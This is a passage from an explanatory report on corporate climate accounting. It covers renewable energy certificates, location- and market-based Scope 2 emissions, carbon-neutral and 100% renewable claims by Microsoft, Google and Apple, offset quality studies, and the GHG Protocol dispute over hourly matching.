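Such a low price is also the main reason to doubt that unbundled certificates get anything built. According to EPA, the average price of American wind power under long-term agreements in 2016 was $22 per MWh, certificates included. An unbundled certificate at 35 cents would have added less than 2% to that. Barraza and Sequera quote a trader who said that the voluntary market had been oversupplied for years, so generators who held out for a higher price would not get one. An investor told them that higher certificate prices would be "a drop in the bucket" compared with the tax credits that renewable projects were losing.

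Developers disagree. Center for Resource Solutions' *Exploring the Role of RECs in Renewable Energy Deployment* summarizes interviews with people in the industry, including four large American developers. They said that certificates often close the last gap in a project's finances, and that in many long-term deals for both power and certificates, the certificates make up about 5% to 25% of total revenue. The Center runs Green-e, a program that certifies RECs, and the developers sell them, so neither is neutral. But the developers know their own budgets, and an academic who uses spot prices in a financial model may well be wrong about a project that sold its certificates ten years ahead. Their evidence mostly concerns long-term deals, though, so it gives much less support to the idea that a certificate sold by an old wind farm for two dollars this year helps finance a project.

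The best-known estimate of this effect comes from a 2022 study by Anders Bjørn and colleagues in *Nature Climate Change*. It examined 115 companies whose climate goals had been approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, a partnership that checks whether corporate goals are in line with climate science. According to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*, certificates accounted for most of the Scope 2 reductions these companies reported from 2015 to 2019. The companies together reported a 31% cut in emissions, but according to Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions drops*, two-thirds of it came from certificates that were unlikely to have reduced emissions, which leaves a real cut of about 10%.

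The study also projected that, unless the accounting changed, 42% of the Scope 2 cuts the companies had pledged would not be real reductions in pollution, according to Accounting Today's *Companies’ climate goals in jeopardy from flawed energy credits*. People sometimes misquote this figure as the share of past cuts that were fake.

University of Edinburgh Business School's *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022) bases its result on earlier work, not on its own count of wind farms. In the paper's words, that work found certificates "unlikely to lead to additional renewable energy production". If the developers are partly right, the real cut in emissions was between 10% and 31%.

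In *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025) calculated what 206 companies would each have reported under stricter rules that accepted a certificate only if it came from nearby, from a fairly new plant and through a power purchase agreement. Certificate purchases had more than doubled between the companies' base year, typically 2019, and 2022. With all three restrictions, the companies' combined cut in Scope 2 emissions fell from 21% to 17%, and the share of companies behind on their targets rose from 28% to 50%.

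Such a small change in the total would put so many more companies behind partly because big emitters dominate the total, while every company counts equally in the share. A small change can also be enough to make a company miss its target. A company that needed a 20% cut and reported 22% would fall behind if the new rules took away three percentage points. The stricter rules would also remove certificates from the base year, so a company that has always bought doubtful certificates would report higher emissions in both years and might show much the same progress. The restrictions would improve the results of a few companies that had switched from doubtful certificates to acceptable ones.

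These findings are much milder than those of 2022. The earlier study discounted most certificates because they probably had no effect, while the later one discounted only those that would fail three tests. The samples and years also differ. So the 17% is not a corrected estimate of the real cut.

### The Guardian's comparison of the two methods

In September 2024, the Guardian compared the two methods for the data centers that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple run themselves. According to TechInformed, the newspaper put these data centers' emissions from 2020 to 2022 at 662% above the official figure, or 7.62 times as much. The Guardian left out Amazon because it could not separate Amazon's data center emissions from those of the company's other businesses.

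Computing's *Big Tech's datacentre emissions much higher than officially reported* repeats the most striking individual results. Meta's 2022 emissions were 273 tonnes by the market-based method and more than 3.8 million by the location-based one. Microsoft's were 280,782 tonnes and 6.1 million, about 22 times as much. Meta's location-based figure is about 13,900 times its market-based one, not the often-cited 19,000 times that Landymore gives in *One Big Lie*.

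Even the correct ratio is not very informative. If Meta's last 273 tonnes came from electricity on a grid like the one in the worked example, about 680 more certificates, costing about $1,400, would have brought its market-based figure to zero and made the ratio infinite. The difference in tonnes is a better guide because it shows how far a company's purchases have lowered its market-based figure below its location-based one.

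The phrase "officially reported" is also misleading, because the companies report location-based figures too. Microsoft's fact sheet lists them directly above the market-based ones. It gives company-wide emissions for fiscal year 2022 as 6.4 million tonnes by the location-based method and 288,029 tonnes by the market-based method. These figures are close to what the Guardian found for Microsoft's data centers.

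### The case for the market-based figure

The Guardian's coverage treats the location-based figure as the true one. Jay Dietrich of the Uptime Institute told the newspaper that it was "the right metric" for the energy a data center actually consumes. But the location-based method is seriously flawed because it gives a company almost no credit for power plants that its contracts helped to build.

Suppose the operator in the worked example signs an agreement that gets a new wind farm built on its own grid, and the wind farm generates 100,000 MWh a year. The grid supplies 50 million MWh a year and emits 20 million tonnes. If the wind power replaces an average mix of other generation, the grid's emissions fall by 40,000 tonnes, or 0.2%. The operator's location-based figure also falls by 0.2%, from 40,000 tonnes to 39,920, so the operator can report a cut of only 80 tonnes even though it caused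 a cut of 40,000. If the wind farm were on a dirtier grid in another state, the benefit might be greater, but the operator's location-based figure would not fall at all.

Center for Resource Solutions' *CRS Guidance for Participation in the GHG Protocol Scope 2 Update* (2025) adds that people buy electricity from a particular source through contracts, because physical delivery cannot show where it came from. The Center has a stake in the question, but experts without one generally agreed, at workshops described in Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy's *Revising the Greenhouse Gas Protocol*, that market-based accounting had encouraged companies to invest in wind and solar power. Technology companies have been the largest buyers. Sierra Club's *The Carbon Footprint of Amazon, Google, and Facebook Is Growing* cites an estimate that five of them account for more than half of the global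 corporate renewables market, about 45 gigawatts.

Purchases don't account for all corporate progress on Scope 2 emissions. American public companies have lowered both their location-based and market-based figures since 2021, though the market-based figure fell faster, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Emission Impossible* (2026).

The location-based figure gives a fair idea of the pollution from generating the electricity a company uses. The market-based figure records what the company has bought, but it counts a two-dollar certificate from an old wind farm the same as a contract that got a new one built. Neither figure measures how much the company's decisions changed total emissions, which is what most people want to know.

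A company that publishes both figures still has to choose one when it adds up its total emissions or sets a target, so publishing both helps only readers who look at both. Microsoft uses the market-based figure for its total and its targets. Its total for the 2024 fiscal year was 16.7 million tonnes, but would have been about 26.4 million with the location-based figure.

### Microsoft's change of practice

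Microsoft later stopped using some of its certificates, which shows how much they had lowered its reported emissions. In its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report*, which covers the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, the company says it is "pausing" its use of "non-additional, unbundled renewable energy certificates" in favor of investments that bring new power to the grid. Scope 2 emissions rose from nearly 2% of its reported total to 13% in a single year.

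| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used (million MWh) | 29.83 | 37.03 | +24% |
| Location-based Scope 2 (million tonnes) | 9.96 | 12.03 | +21% |
| Market-based Scope 2 (million tonnes) | 0.26 | 2.71 | +945% |

Microsoft blames both the growth of its data centers and the change of practice, but ESG Today's *Microsoft’s Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals* points out that the company does not quantify how much each contributed. The fact sheet allows a rough estimate. If Microsoft had kept its old practice and its market-based emissions had grown in line with its electricity use, they would have risen from about 259,000 tonnes to 322,000. They rose to 2,707,000. By this estimate, growth explains about 60,000 tonnes of the increase and the change of practice explains nearly 2.4 million, or 97%.

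The split is approximate, because faster growth also meant that Microsoft needed more electricity than its long-term contracts covered. Some of those 2.4 million tonnes would not have appeared if its data centers had stayed the same size. But the company relied heavily on short-term certificates even before the latest growth. In fiscal 2024 it matched all of its electricity with renewable purchases, yet by its own measure only 78% of it came from longer-term contracts, its own generation and the renewable part of the local grid. Short-term certificates must have covered most or all of the remaining 22%.

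The regional figures show where they mattered. In North America, market-based emissions were about 1,300 tonnes before the change and 1,200 after it, so long-term contracts evidently covered nearly everything there. In Asia they went from 233,000 tonnes to just over 2 million, and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa from 25,000 to 624,000. (The North American location-based figure is still about 5,000 times the market-based one, another reason not to treat a huge ratio as proof of worthless certificates.)

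Microsoft dropped only some unbundled certificates. The fact sheet calls these "spot" certificates and defines them as unbundled certificates that do not come through a utility contract and that the seller delivers in full within two years of the deal. Unbundled certificates under longer contracts still count. Contract length is a sensible rule of thumb, but a long contract with an old dam could qualify without adding any clean power.

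By this report's definition, the earlier figures were gamed to the extent that the certificates did not reduce emissions, even though Microsoft followed the rules and published the location-based figure alongside. Microsoft itself calls the certificates "non-additional". Its data don't prove this, because they cannot show whether any wind farm or dam produced less once Microsoft stopped paying. However, they show that a company could keep well over a million tonnes out of its reported emissions with purchases it no longer considers worthwhile.

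Microsoft deserves some credit for the change, because it could easily have avoided the bad headlines. Its renewable purchases fell about 2.5 million MWh short of its electricity use in fiscal 2025. At the Texas price, certificates for that amount would have cost about $5 million. Certificates for Asia may be much more expensive, but even ten times the Texas price would have brought the total to only about $52 million, compared with Microsoft's revenue of $282 billion. Melanie Nakagawa, its chief sustainability officer, said in Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* that the decision raises reported emissions in the near term but creates "greater long-term environmental value".

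However, Microsoft did not recalculate earlier years on the new basis, so its market-based figures include spot certificates up to fiscal 2024 but not in fiscal 2025. Someone who looks only at the market-based row of the table will think that Microsoft's electricity became ten times dirtier in a year. Location-based emissions rose 21%, slightly less than electricity use. In the same report, Microsoft says that it matched 100% of its electricity with renewable energy, which is true only under a wider definition that counts the renewable part of the local grid.

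### Google's figure for a single prompt

AI companies also use the market-based method in what they publish about their models. In August 2025, Google released a technical paper, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, which estimated the footprint of a median text prompt to its Gemini apps at 0.24 watt-hours of electricity and 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent.

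Google's energy estimate for a prompt is fairly thorough. It covers the chips that run the model, idle machines and the overhead that PUE measures, but not the energy used to train the model. The emissions estimate is market-based, so it reflects Google's clean energy purchases as well as the electricity the prompt uses. On a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, the prompt's 0.24 watt-hours would produce about 0.1 grams of emissions from electricity alone. That is more than three times Google's figure, even though Google's figure also includes a share of the emissions from making the hardware.

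Google also reported that over twelve months, energy per prompt fell 33-fold and emissions per prompt fell 44-fold. Most of the fall in emissions came from using less energy, which would reduce emissions by either method. But the emissions Google counted per unit of energy also fell by about a quarter, and Google credits its clean energy purchases for part of the improvement. The paper gives no location-based figure for the prompt. The 2015 guidance does not require one, because its rule that companies report emissions by both methods applies to a company's total emissions, not to those of a single product.

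## Carbon neutral and 100% renewable: what the claims assert

Most customers never read a company's emissions tables and are more likely to see a phrase such as "carbon neutral" or "100% renewable" on a web page or a product's box. The meaning of each phrase depends on which emissions the company counts, over what period, and what it may buy to cancel them. Companies that use the same phrase often make different choices.

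The Greenhouse Gas Protocol sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers what the company emits directly, for example from backup generators. Scope 2 covers the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of its value chain, such as the factories that make its servers.

### Five claims

A company that calls itself carbon neutral claims to have cancelled out a year's emissions, usually by paying for emission cuts elsewhere. The company chooses which emissions the claim covers. Microsoft's claim covered Scope 1, market-based Scope 2 and business air travel. In fiscal 2024 these came to at most 663,000 tonnes, or about 4% of the total it reported.

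A company with a net-zero target normally promises that, by a future year, it will cut most of the emissions across its whole value chain and remove carbon dioxide from the air to balance the rest. Fortune's *AI has destroyed Google's promise of carbon neutrality* (2024) quotes a comparison of offsetting alone to exercising without changing one's diet, whereas net zero requires both. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks corporate climate goals, issued a new net-zero standard in 2026. Larger companies that follow it must support carbon removal from 2035, starting at 1% of their ongoing emissions and reaching 100% by their net-zero year, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *SBTi Net-Zero Standard V2.0*. But NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* notes that the standard makes long-term net-zero targets optional.

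A company is carbon negative if it removes more carbon than it emits. Microsoft has promised to be carbon negative by 2030, counting all three scopes of emissions. It has also promised that by 2050 it will remove as much carbon dioxide as it has emitted directly or through its electricity use since its founding in 1975.

A pledge's name is a poor guide to how demanding it is. *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (Day, Mooldijk and colleagues, 2025) compared the pledges of five technology companies. Apple's pledge to be "carbon neutral" by 2030 includes a 75% cut in emissions across its value chain from 2015 levels, while Meta's pledge to be "net zero" by the same year includes no specific cut.

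The other two claims concern only electricity. A company that claims "100% renewable" has matched its annual electricity use with renewable purchases. "24/7 carbon-free" is much stricter. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* describes Google's version as matching demand with carbon-free supply every hour in every region where it operates. Unlike renewable electricity, carbon-free electricity includes nuclear power.

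| Claim | What it usually counts | Period | What the company may buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon neutral | Emissions the company selects | One year | Offsets and certificates |
| Net zero | All three scopes | A future target year | Certificates, and carbon removal for what is left after deep cuts |
| Carbon negative | All three scopes, in Microsoft's case | 2030, in Microsoft's case | Certificates, and more carbon removal than remaining emissions |
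| 100% renewable | Electricity | One year | Certificates and contracts, but not offsets |
| 24/7 carbon-free | Electricity | Every hour | Clean power from the same hour and region, but not offsets |

### What a carbon offset represents

A carbon offset is a credit for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has kept out of the air or removed from it. For a project that avoids emissions, the number of credits depends on a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the project.

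Suppose a forest owner forecasts that farmers will clear 500 hectares a year. The owner pays for guards, and the farmers clear only 300. If each hectare stores 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the owner can sell credits for the other 200 hectares, or 80,000 tonnes a year. But if the farmers would have cleared only 320 hectares without the guards, the guards saved just 20 hectares, or 8,000 tonnes, and 90% of the credits represent no reduction. Satellites can confirm that 300 hectares were cleared, but nobody can observe how many would have been cleared without the guards, and the owner earns more by forecasting a higher number.

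The largest assessment of such credits is a 2024 study by Benedict Probst and colleagues in *Nature Communications*. They combined 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects with 51 studies of similar work done without credits. The projects had issued credits for almost a billion tonnes, about a fifth of all credits issued by then. They estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions. The share was 68% for projects that destroy HFC-23, a potent industrial gas, 25% for avoided deforestation and 11% for cleaner cookstoves. They found no statistically significant reduction for Chinese wind farms.

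A 2023 study in *Science* by Thales West and colleagues examined 26 forest projects in six countries. The researchers built a new baseline for each project from similar forests that had no project, and found that most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. Verra, which runs the largest registry for these credits, disputed the method. Its objection has some merit because a comparison forest also gives only an estimate of what would have happened without the project, but the researchers had no credits to sell.

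Neither study reports the quality of any one buyer's credits. A company that vets its projects carefully could do much better than 16%, and one that buys the cheapest credits could do worse.

### Google's claim, from 2007 to 2023

In *Carbon neutrality by end of 2007*, Hoelzle (2007) announced that Google would become carbon neutral within months. The company counted emissions from purchased electricity, commuting, business travel, construction and server manufacturing, an unusually wide boundary for the time. Hoelzle called offsets "a temporary tool" for taking responsibility while Google developed better strategies. Google's *Reducing our carbon footprint* (2009) reported that by May 2009 the company had offset all of its 2007 emissions and part of its 2008 emissions.

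Google used carbon offsets for sixteen years, though they were meant to be temporary. *10 Years of Carbon Neutrality* (2017), a Google report, says that more than 40 projects had delivered over 16 million tonnes of offsets. Google put its total avoided emissions over those ten years at more than 21 million tonnes, so offsets supplied roughly three-quarters of the total. The company said its checks, which included site visits and interviews, allowed it "to be certain" that a project would not have happened without the money from offsets. Such checks can weed out bad projects, but they cannot make anyone certain of what would have happened without the money.

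The 2017 review also announced a narrower boundary. Google had been offsetting some of the emissions from making its servers and building its data centers, and it now moved that money into programs to cut emissions at its suppliers. This may well have been a better use of the money, and Google explained it openly, but the company kept calling itself carbon neutral. A customer who saw the phrase in 2016 and again in 2018 could not tell from the phrase that it now covered less. The emissions Google stopped offsetting belong to Scope 3, which by 2025 made up 80% of the emissions it counts toward its climate targets, according to ESG Dive.

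Google stopped claiming carbon neutrality in its 2024 environmental report. Bloomberg Law's *Google Is No Longer Claiming to Be Carbon Neutral* (2024) quotes the report: "Starting in 2023, we're no longer maintaining operational carbon neutrality." The article links the change to the end of Google's mass purchases of cheap offsets. Rappler's *Google claims no longer carbon neutral* quotes Google's own explanation, that it was "focusing on accelerating an array of carbon solutions and partnerships" to work toward net zero by 2030.

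Fortune instead blamed the growth in emissions from AI. That growth made neutrality more expensive, but it cannot be the whole explanation. A company can stay "carbon neutral" at any level of emissions if it buys enough offsets, and the offsets Google was buying were cheap, so it could probably have kept the claim if it had wanted to.

Since 2023, Google has subtracted no carbon credits from its reported emissions. ESG Dive reports that Google plans to start counting credits again in 2030, for carbon removal and for the destruction of "superpollutants" (gases that warm the climate much more than carbon dioxide does). Google's net-zero goal for the same year includes halving its emissions from their 2019 level. By 2025 they had risen 81% above that level, so Google would have to cut them by 72% in five years. Google's *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* describes its 2030 goals as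 "intentionally aspirational".

### From 100% to 65%

Google now also publishes the share of its electricity that was carbon-free in the hour and region in which it was used. S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) puts the average for its data centers at 66% in 2024 and 65% in 2025. The Asia-Pacific average was 13%, partly because Singapore, Taiwan and Japan have little room for wind and solar farms. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) gives 86% for a data center in Mesa, Arizona.

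Google's *2025 Environmental Report* (2025) states that the company has matched its electricity use with renewable purchases every year since 2017. In 2024, it therefore scored 100% on the older measure, annual global matching, and 66% on hourly, regional matching. Google deserves credit for publishing the lower figure and for breaking it down by region, since an average alone would hide the 13%.

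But even this percentage can stay nearly flat while the use of electricity that is not carbon-free grows. Google's data centers used 42 million megawatt-hours (MWh) in 2025, about 38% more than the year before. If the averages are weighted by electricity use, the amount that was not carbon-free rose from about 10 million MWh to nearly 15 million, while the carbon-free percentage fell by one point.

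### How Microsoft reported both 100% and 2.7 million tonnes

In 2026, Nakagawa and Walsh announced in *A milestone achievement in our journey to carbon negative* that Microsoft had met its goal of matching 100% of its annual global electricity use with renewable energy. For the fiscal year that ended in June 2025, Microsoft also reported 2.7 million tonnes of Scope 2 emissions by the market-based method, which counts renewable purchases as zero emissions. The two figures appear to conflict.

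Microsoft begins explaining the claim in an endnote to its sustainability report, 58 pages after making it. The company counts renewable energy from long-term contracts, generally for new projects, which makes up more than 90% of the total, and "grid mix", the renewable part of the ordinary electricity that its utilities deliver. It doesn't count the short-term certificates that it stopped buying in 2025.

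Contracts covered 93% of the 37.0 million MWh that Microsoft used, so the grid mix must have supplied the other 2.5 million. The Scope 2 calculation, however, generally assigns electricity without a contract the grid's average emissions, including those from coal and gas.

That still doesn't account for all the emissions. Dividing 2.7 million tonnes by 2.5 million MWh gives 1.09 tonnes per MWh, which is about what a coal-fired power station emits and far above the average for almost any national grid. Much more than 2.5 million MWh must therefore have lacked a contract that counted for Scope 2.

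A footnote to the announcement suggests why. Microsoft calculates its percentage "on a global, annual basis", so a surplus of wind power in one region can make up for a shortage in another. The same-market rule for Scope 2 doesn't allow this. The regional figures fit this explanation, since North America had almost no market-based emissions while Asia had 2 million tonnes.

A made-up company with two sites shows how the two rules work together. Site B's grid is half renewable and emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh on average.

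| | Site A | Site B | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used (MWh) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Renewable contracts in the same market (MWh) | 120,000 | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Grid mix (MWh) | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total counted as renewable (MWh) | 120,000 | 80,000 | 200,000 |
| Market-based emissions (tonnes) | 0 | 16,000 | 16,000 |

The company can report 100% renewable electricity because its renewable purchases plus the renewable share of its grid power equal its total use. It must also report 16,000 tonnes of emissions because no contract covered 40,000 MWh at Site B, and the surplus at Site A can't count toward it.

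Microsoft's claim is true by the company's own published formula. That formula is stricter than many companies' in one respect, since it excludes short-term certificates. Counting grid mix is also defensible, because Microsoft's target was to have contracts for all of its "carbon-emitting electricity". But few readers of "100%" will guess that the figure allows for a coal-heavy grid in Asia and a surplus of contracts elsewhere. Microsoft has a net renewable position, which Moustafa Ramadan, an analyst quoted in PV Tech's *Technical realities could ‘potentially undermine’ Microsoft’s 100% renewables boast*, distinguished from being "exclusively green".

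Microsoft has dropped its carbon-neutral claim too. When it gave up short-term certificates in February 2025, it also stopped buying carbon removal credits from existing projects to support that claim, and it no longer tracks whether it is carbon neutral. It acknowledges that this may "temporarily move us out of a carbon-neutral position".

### Courts and legislators

Apple advertised some versions of its Apple Watch as its first carbon-neutral products. It reduced the emissions from making and using the watches and covered the rest with credits, some from eucalyptus plantations in Paraguay. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group, sued. In August 2025 a regional court in Frankfurt ruled that the advertising misled consumers and ordered Apple to stop using the claim in Germany.

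The court objected that Apple could not guarantee that anyone would renew the leases on three-quarters of the plantation land, which were due to end in 2029. It thought buyers would expect the carbon to stay in the trees until around 2050. The court did not find that Apple had miscalculated the watch's emissions, and Apple said the ruling had largely upheld its approach. A company that relied on longer leases might have won.

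EU legislators went further and banned a whole type of claim. Under Directive 2024/825, which has applied since 27 September 2026, a business may not claim on the basis of offsetting that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive impact on the environment in terms of greenhouse gas emissions, whatever the quality of the offsets. The directive added such claims to the list of commercial practices that are always unfair.

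The ban covers both goods and services, but only in dealings with consumers. A cloud provider may not sell "carbon-neutral storage" to a consumer if the claim is based on offsets, but the directive does not cover the same claim in a contract with a bank. A business may still call a product carbon neutral if the claim reflects the product's actual life-cycle emissions, and may advertise that it pays for offset projects as long as the advertising is not misleading.

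The ban on offset claims also covers only claims about products. Google's old claim was about its own operations, so the ban would not have applied to it directly, although the general rules against misleading consumers would have. The ban does not mention renewable energy certificates either, so only the general rules apply to a claim like Microsoft's 100% renewable energy. The directive has a separate rule for promises about the future, such as "net zero by 2030". A company that makes them to consumers needs a public, detailed and realistic plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert must check its progress regularly.

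### Whether the claims paid for clean energy

Defenders of these claims argue that a simple public goal made companies spend more on clean power than they otherwise would have. The amounts are large. Google signed agreements for more than 22 gigawatts (GW) from 2010 to 2024, and Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) lists over 12 GW of new agreements in 2025 alone. Nakagawa and Walsh report that Microsoft has contracted 40 GW in 26 countries since 2020. S&P Global credits Google's long-term contracts with helping to finance dozens of projects.

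However, only 19 of Microsoft's 40 GW of contracted capacity were running at the end of 2025. Some contracts are also for power from plants that already existed. In 2025, Google signed a $3 billion deal for the output of two hydroelectric plants in Pennsylvania that opened before the Second World War.

Microsoft's own figures are better evidence of a real change. In fiscal 2024, long-term contracts, its own generation and grid mix together supplied 78% of its electricity, or about 23 million MWh. A year later, contracts and its own generation alone supplied 34.5 million MWh, an increase of at least 11 million, not counting short-term certificates. Some of the increase may come from old plants on long contracts, but Microsoft says most of its contracted supply comes from new projects in which its involvement was critical.

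The companies' estimates of the emissions they avoided are weaker evidence. Google's estimate for 2025 is 58 million tonnes, measured against a scenario in which it took no action. That baseline is counterfactual, like the forest owner's, and the estimate includes savings from more efficient chips and software that Google had commercial reasons to want anyway. Nakagawa and Walsh credit Microsoft's purchases with reducing its reported Scope 2 emissions by about 25 million tonnes over six years. They subtracted market-based emissions from location-based ones, leaving out short-term certificates, so the figure is the difference between two accounting methods. With those certificates included, the difference in the data sheet is about 41 million tonnes, which implies that roughly 16 million came from certificates Microsoft has since stopped buying.

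It is also unclear how much of the spending the claims caused. S&P Global thinks companies such as Google now buy clean power partly because they need all the electricity they can get and want protection from swings in fossil fuel prices. Google's two largest years for signing clean power contracts were 2024 and 2025, after it had stopped calling itself carbon neutral. Its electricity goals may have driven some of that spending, but the neutrality claim evidently did not.

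## Who writes the accounting rule: the dispute over hourly matching

A company can claim 100% renewable electricity and still run on gas every night, because it compares its purchases with its use over a whole year. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol allows this annual comparison in its market-based method, which calculates emissions from the contracts and certificates a company buys. In October 2025 the Protocol asked for public comment on a stricter rule that would require large companies to match clean electricity to their use hour by hour, and to buy it from power plants that could plausibly supply them. Technology companies lobbied on both sides, and the proposal has since gone back to the experts who drafted it.

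### What the proposal would change

In practice, the current rules let companies use certificates from any time in the same year and from an area as large as the European Union, according to GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*.

Suppose a data center uses 100 MWh every hour, or 2,400 MWh a day. Its operator has a contract with a solar farm that also generates 2,400 MWh a day, but only during ten sunny hours, at 240 MWh an hour. Over the whole day, the contract covers 100% of the data center's use. Under hourly matching, it covers only the 1,000 MWh used in the sunny hours, or 42%, because the operator can't count the surplus 1,400 MWh from those hours toward the 1,400 MWh it uses in the other fourteen. On a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh, the operator would report emissions of 560 tonnes for the day instead of zero.

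| What the operator buys | Clean electricity (MWh a day) | Matched over the day | Matched by the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 2,400 | 100% | 42% |
| Twice as much solar | 4,800 | 100% | 42% |
| Half solar, half from a plant that runs steadily | 2,400 | 100% | 71% |
| Solar, with a battery that stores the surplus | 2,400 | 100% | 100% |

(The last row ignores the energy that a battery loses.)

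More solar power doesn't raise the hourly figure, so an operator that wants to improve it has to pay for storage or for clean power at night. Supporters of the rule want operators to do this because a grid without fossil fuels will need both. But hourly matching does not guarantee additionality, meaning that the operator's purchases lead to new clean power being built. The operator could also reach 100% by buying power from an old hydroelectric dam that runs day and night.

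The second requirement, deliverability, concerns where the electricity is generated. SBTi's *Integrating a decade of learning in voluntary low carbon electricity markets* gives the example of Iceland, which can sell certificates to mainland Europe although no cable connects the two grids. Norway exports at least twice as many certificates as physical electricity. Under the proposal, a data center in Germany could no longer use an Icelandic certificate.

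The proposal softens these requirements. Organizations below a size threshold could keep matching annually. Early analysis suggested that this would exempt most of the companies that report to CDP, while the rule would still cover the vast majority of electricity use. A legacy clause would protect existing long-term contracts. Companies without hourly meter data could estimate it from a load profile, and the simplest profile spreads a site's total use evenly over every hour. That is a reasonable estimate for a data center, which runs around the clock, but it would overstate how much solar power matches the use of a bakery that works mostly at night, because it would shift much of the bakery's consumption into daylight hours.

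One change would raise the emissions a company reports for electricity its purchases don't cover. Where no residual mix is available, the company would have to use an emission factor for fossil fuels instead of the ordinary grid average.

### Who wants which rule

In December 2025, Semafor's *Tech giants clash over how to measure their carbon footprint* reported that Amazon and Meta were opposing rivals such as Google. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how Google already tracks its clean energy by the hour, using certificates that record when the power was generated. Google's hourly score for 2025 was 65%, so a strict hourly rule would raise its reported emissions too, but Google would probably look better than rivals whose wind and solar contracts are on distant grids.

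More than 60 firms, including Apple and Amazon, signed a joint statement against making the changes mandatory. They warned of higher electricity prices, fewer buyers of clean energy and slower investment in renewable projects, according to *Apple, Amazon Lead 60+ Firms to Ease Global Carbon Reporting Rules*. Amazon and Meta also promote the Emissions First Partnership, which wants companies to get credit for the emissions their purchases avoid, wherever the power plants are.

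This approach, often called impact accounting, rests on the reasonable observation that a new solar farm cuts more emissions where it replaces coal than where the grid is already clean. Suppose the data center's 2,400 MWh cause 960 tonnes of emissions, and a solar farm in another, coal-heavy region avoids 0.8 tonnes per MWh. The operator could offset its emissions by buying 1,200 MWh from that farm, half as much as it uses. An hourly rule that requires deliverability would give the operator no credit for the purchase.

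Avoided emissions have the same weakness as carbon offsets because both depend on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise. NewClimate Institute calls key parts of the Emissions First proposal a "simple repackaging" of offsetting, and NRDC's *The Once in a Generation Chance to Fix Corporate Emissions Reporting* makes much the same criticism. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol's position in 2025 was that companies could report avoided emissions next to their Scope 2 total but not subtract them from it.

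WattTime, a nonprofit that campaigns for impact accounting, sees an alternative to both a strict, effective rule and a lax, ineffective one. In Trellis's *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul*, its co-founder Gavin McCormick called this "a third option" that would be cheap and do more for the climate. WattTime's *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision* says that the expert working group had proposed impact accounting within Scope 2, but that the board released only part of the proposal, for use outside Scope 2.

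WattTime also claims, too strongly, that an "overwhelming body of academic research" predicts little or no climate benefit from the hourly rule. GHG Protocol cites several studies that found the opposite, though it concedes that annual matching can be effective and cheaper in some circumstances.

### What the models can settle

Supporters of hourly matching who cited research mostly cited electricity grid models from Princeton University's ZERO Lab, the Technical University of Berlin and the International Energy Agency. Such a model simulates which power plants investors build and how much each one runs, first without a company's purchases and then with them. The difference in emissions is the effect of the purchases. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) includes only respondents' general description of the studies' shared conclusion, which is that hourly matching can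 influence how much a company's purchases change grid emissions.

Where solar power is already profitable, someone would have built the solar farm anyway, so a company that buys its certificates changes little. Clean power is scarce at seven on a winter evening, so a company that must buy it for that hour may lead someone to build more supply.

Opponents also cited models, mostly to estimate the cost of hourly matching. Nellissery and Todea (2026), in *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*, report an analysis by a Canadian group that represents corporate buyers of renewable power. The group found that hourly matching would raise the cost of power purchase agreements by 98% to 139%, depending on the buyer's industry. It also found that buyers who match by the year already cover 40% of hours, and that each further step costs more than the last. It therefore suggests interim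 targets between 40% and 100%. The group has a stake because its members would pay the higher prices, but one would expect rising costs from the solar example, where the first 42% comes easily and the rest requires batteries or another kind of plant.

Both findings can be right because they concern different things. A rule's climate benefit depends on how much each purchase reduces emissions and on how many companies keep buying. If the hourly rule tripled the effect of each purchase but drove away half the buyers, the total benefit would still rise by half. If it drove away three-quarters of them, the total would fall by a quarter. WattTime, the GHG Management Institute and the energy research group RMI discuss this kind of loss of buyers in white papers. A grid model can't easily predict the loss because it depends on why companies buy clean power.

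The number of buyers matters a good deal if the industry's own estimate is roughly right. Resources' *Is Accuracy the Right Criterion for Updating Greenhouse Gas Accounting Standards* cites the Clean Energy Buyers Association's estimate that corporate buyers drove as much as 41% of American investment in renewable energy from 2014 to 2024. Some of those projects would surely have gone ahead without corporate buyers.

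The companies also paid for some of the research. *Amazon, Meta and Big Tech's bid to rewrite the rules* (2024), a Financial Times investigation republished by The Irish Times, found that companies including Amazon, Meta and Google had lobbied the Greenhouse Gas Protocol and financed research that helped support their positions. Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, which published expert discussions of the revision, thanks Google for a gift supporting its research on greenhouse gas accounting, though the center decides how to spend such gifts. Readers should know who paid for these models because the models rest on many assumptions about prices and behavior, although funding does not make a result wrong.

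### The consultation

The consultation ran from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026 and drew 1,072 responses from 56 countries. Companies, industry groups and consultants submitted 62% of the responses. Of all respondents, 909 rated hourly matching on a scale of 1 to 5. GHG Protocol counts a 4 or 5 as support and a 1 or 2 as little or no support.

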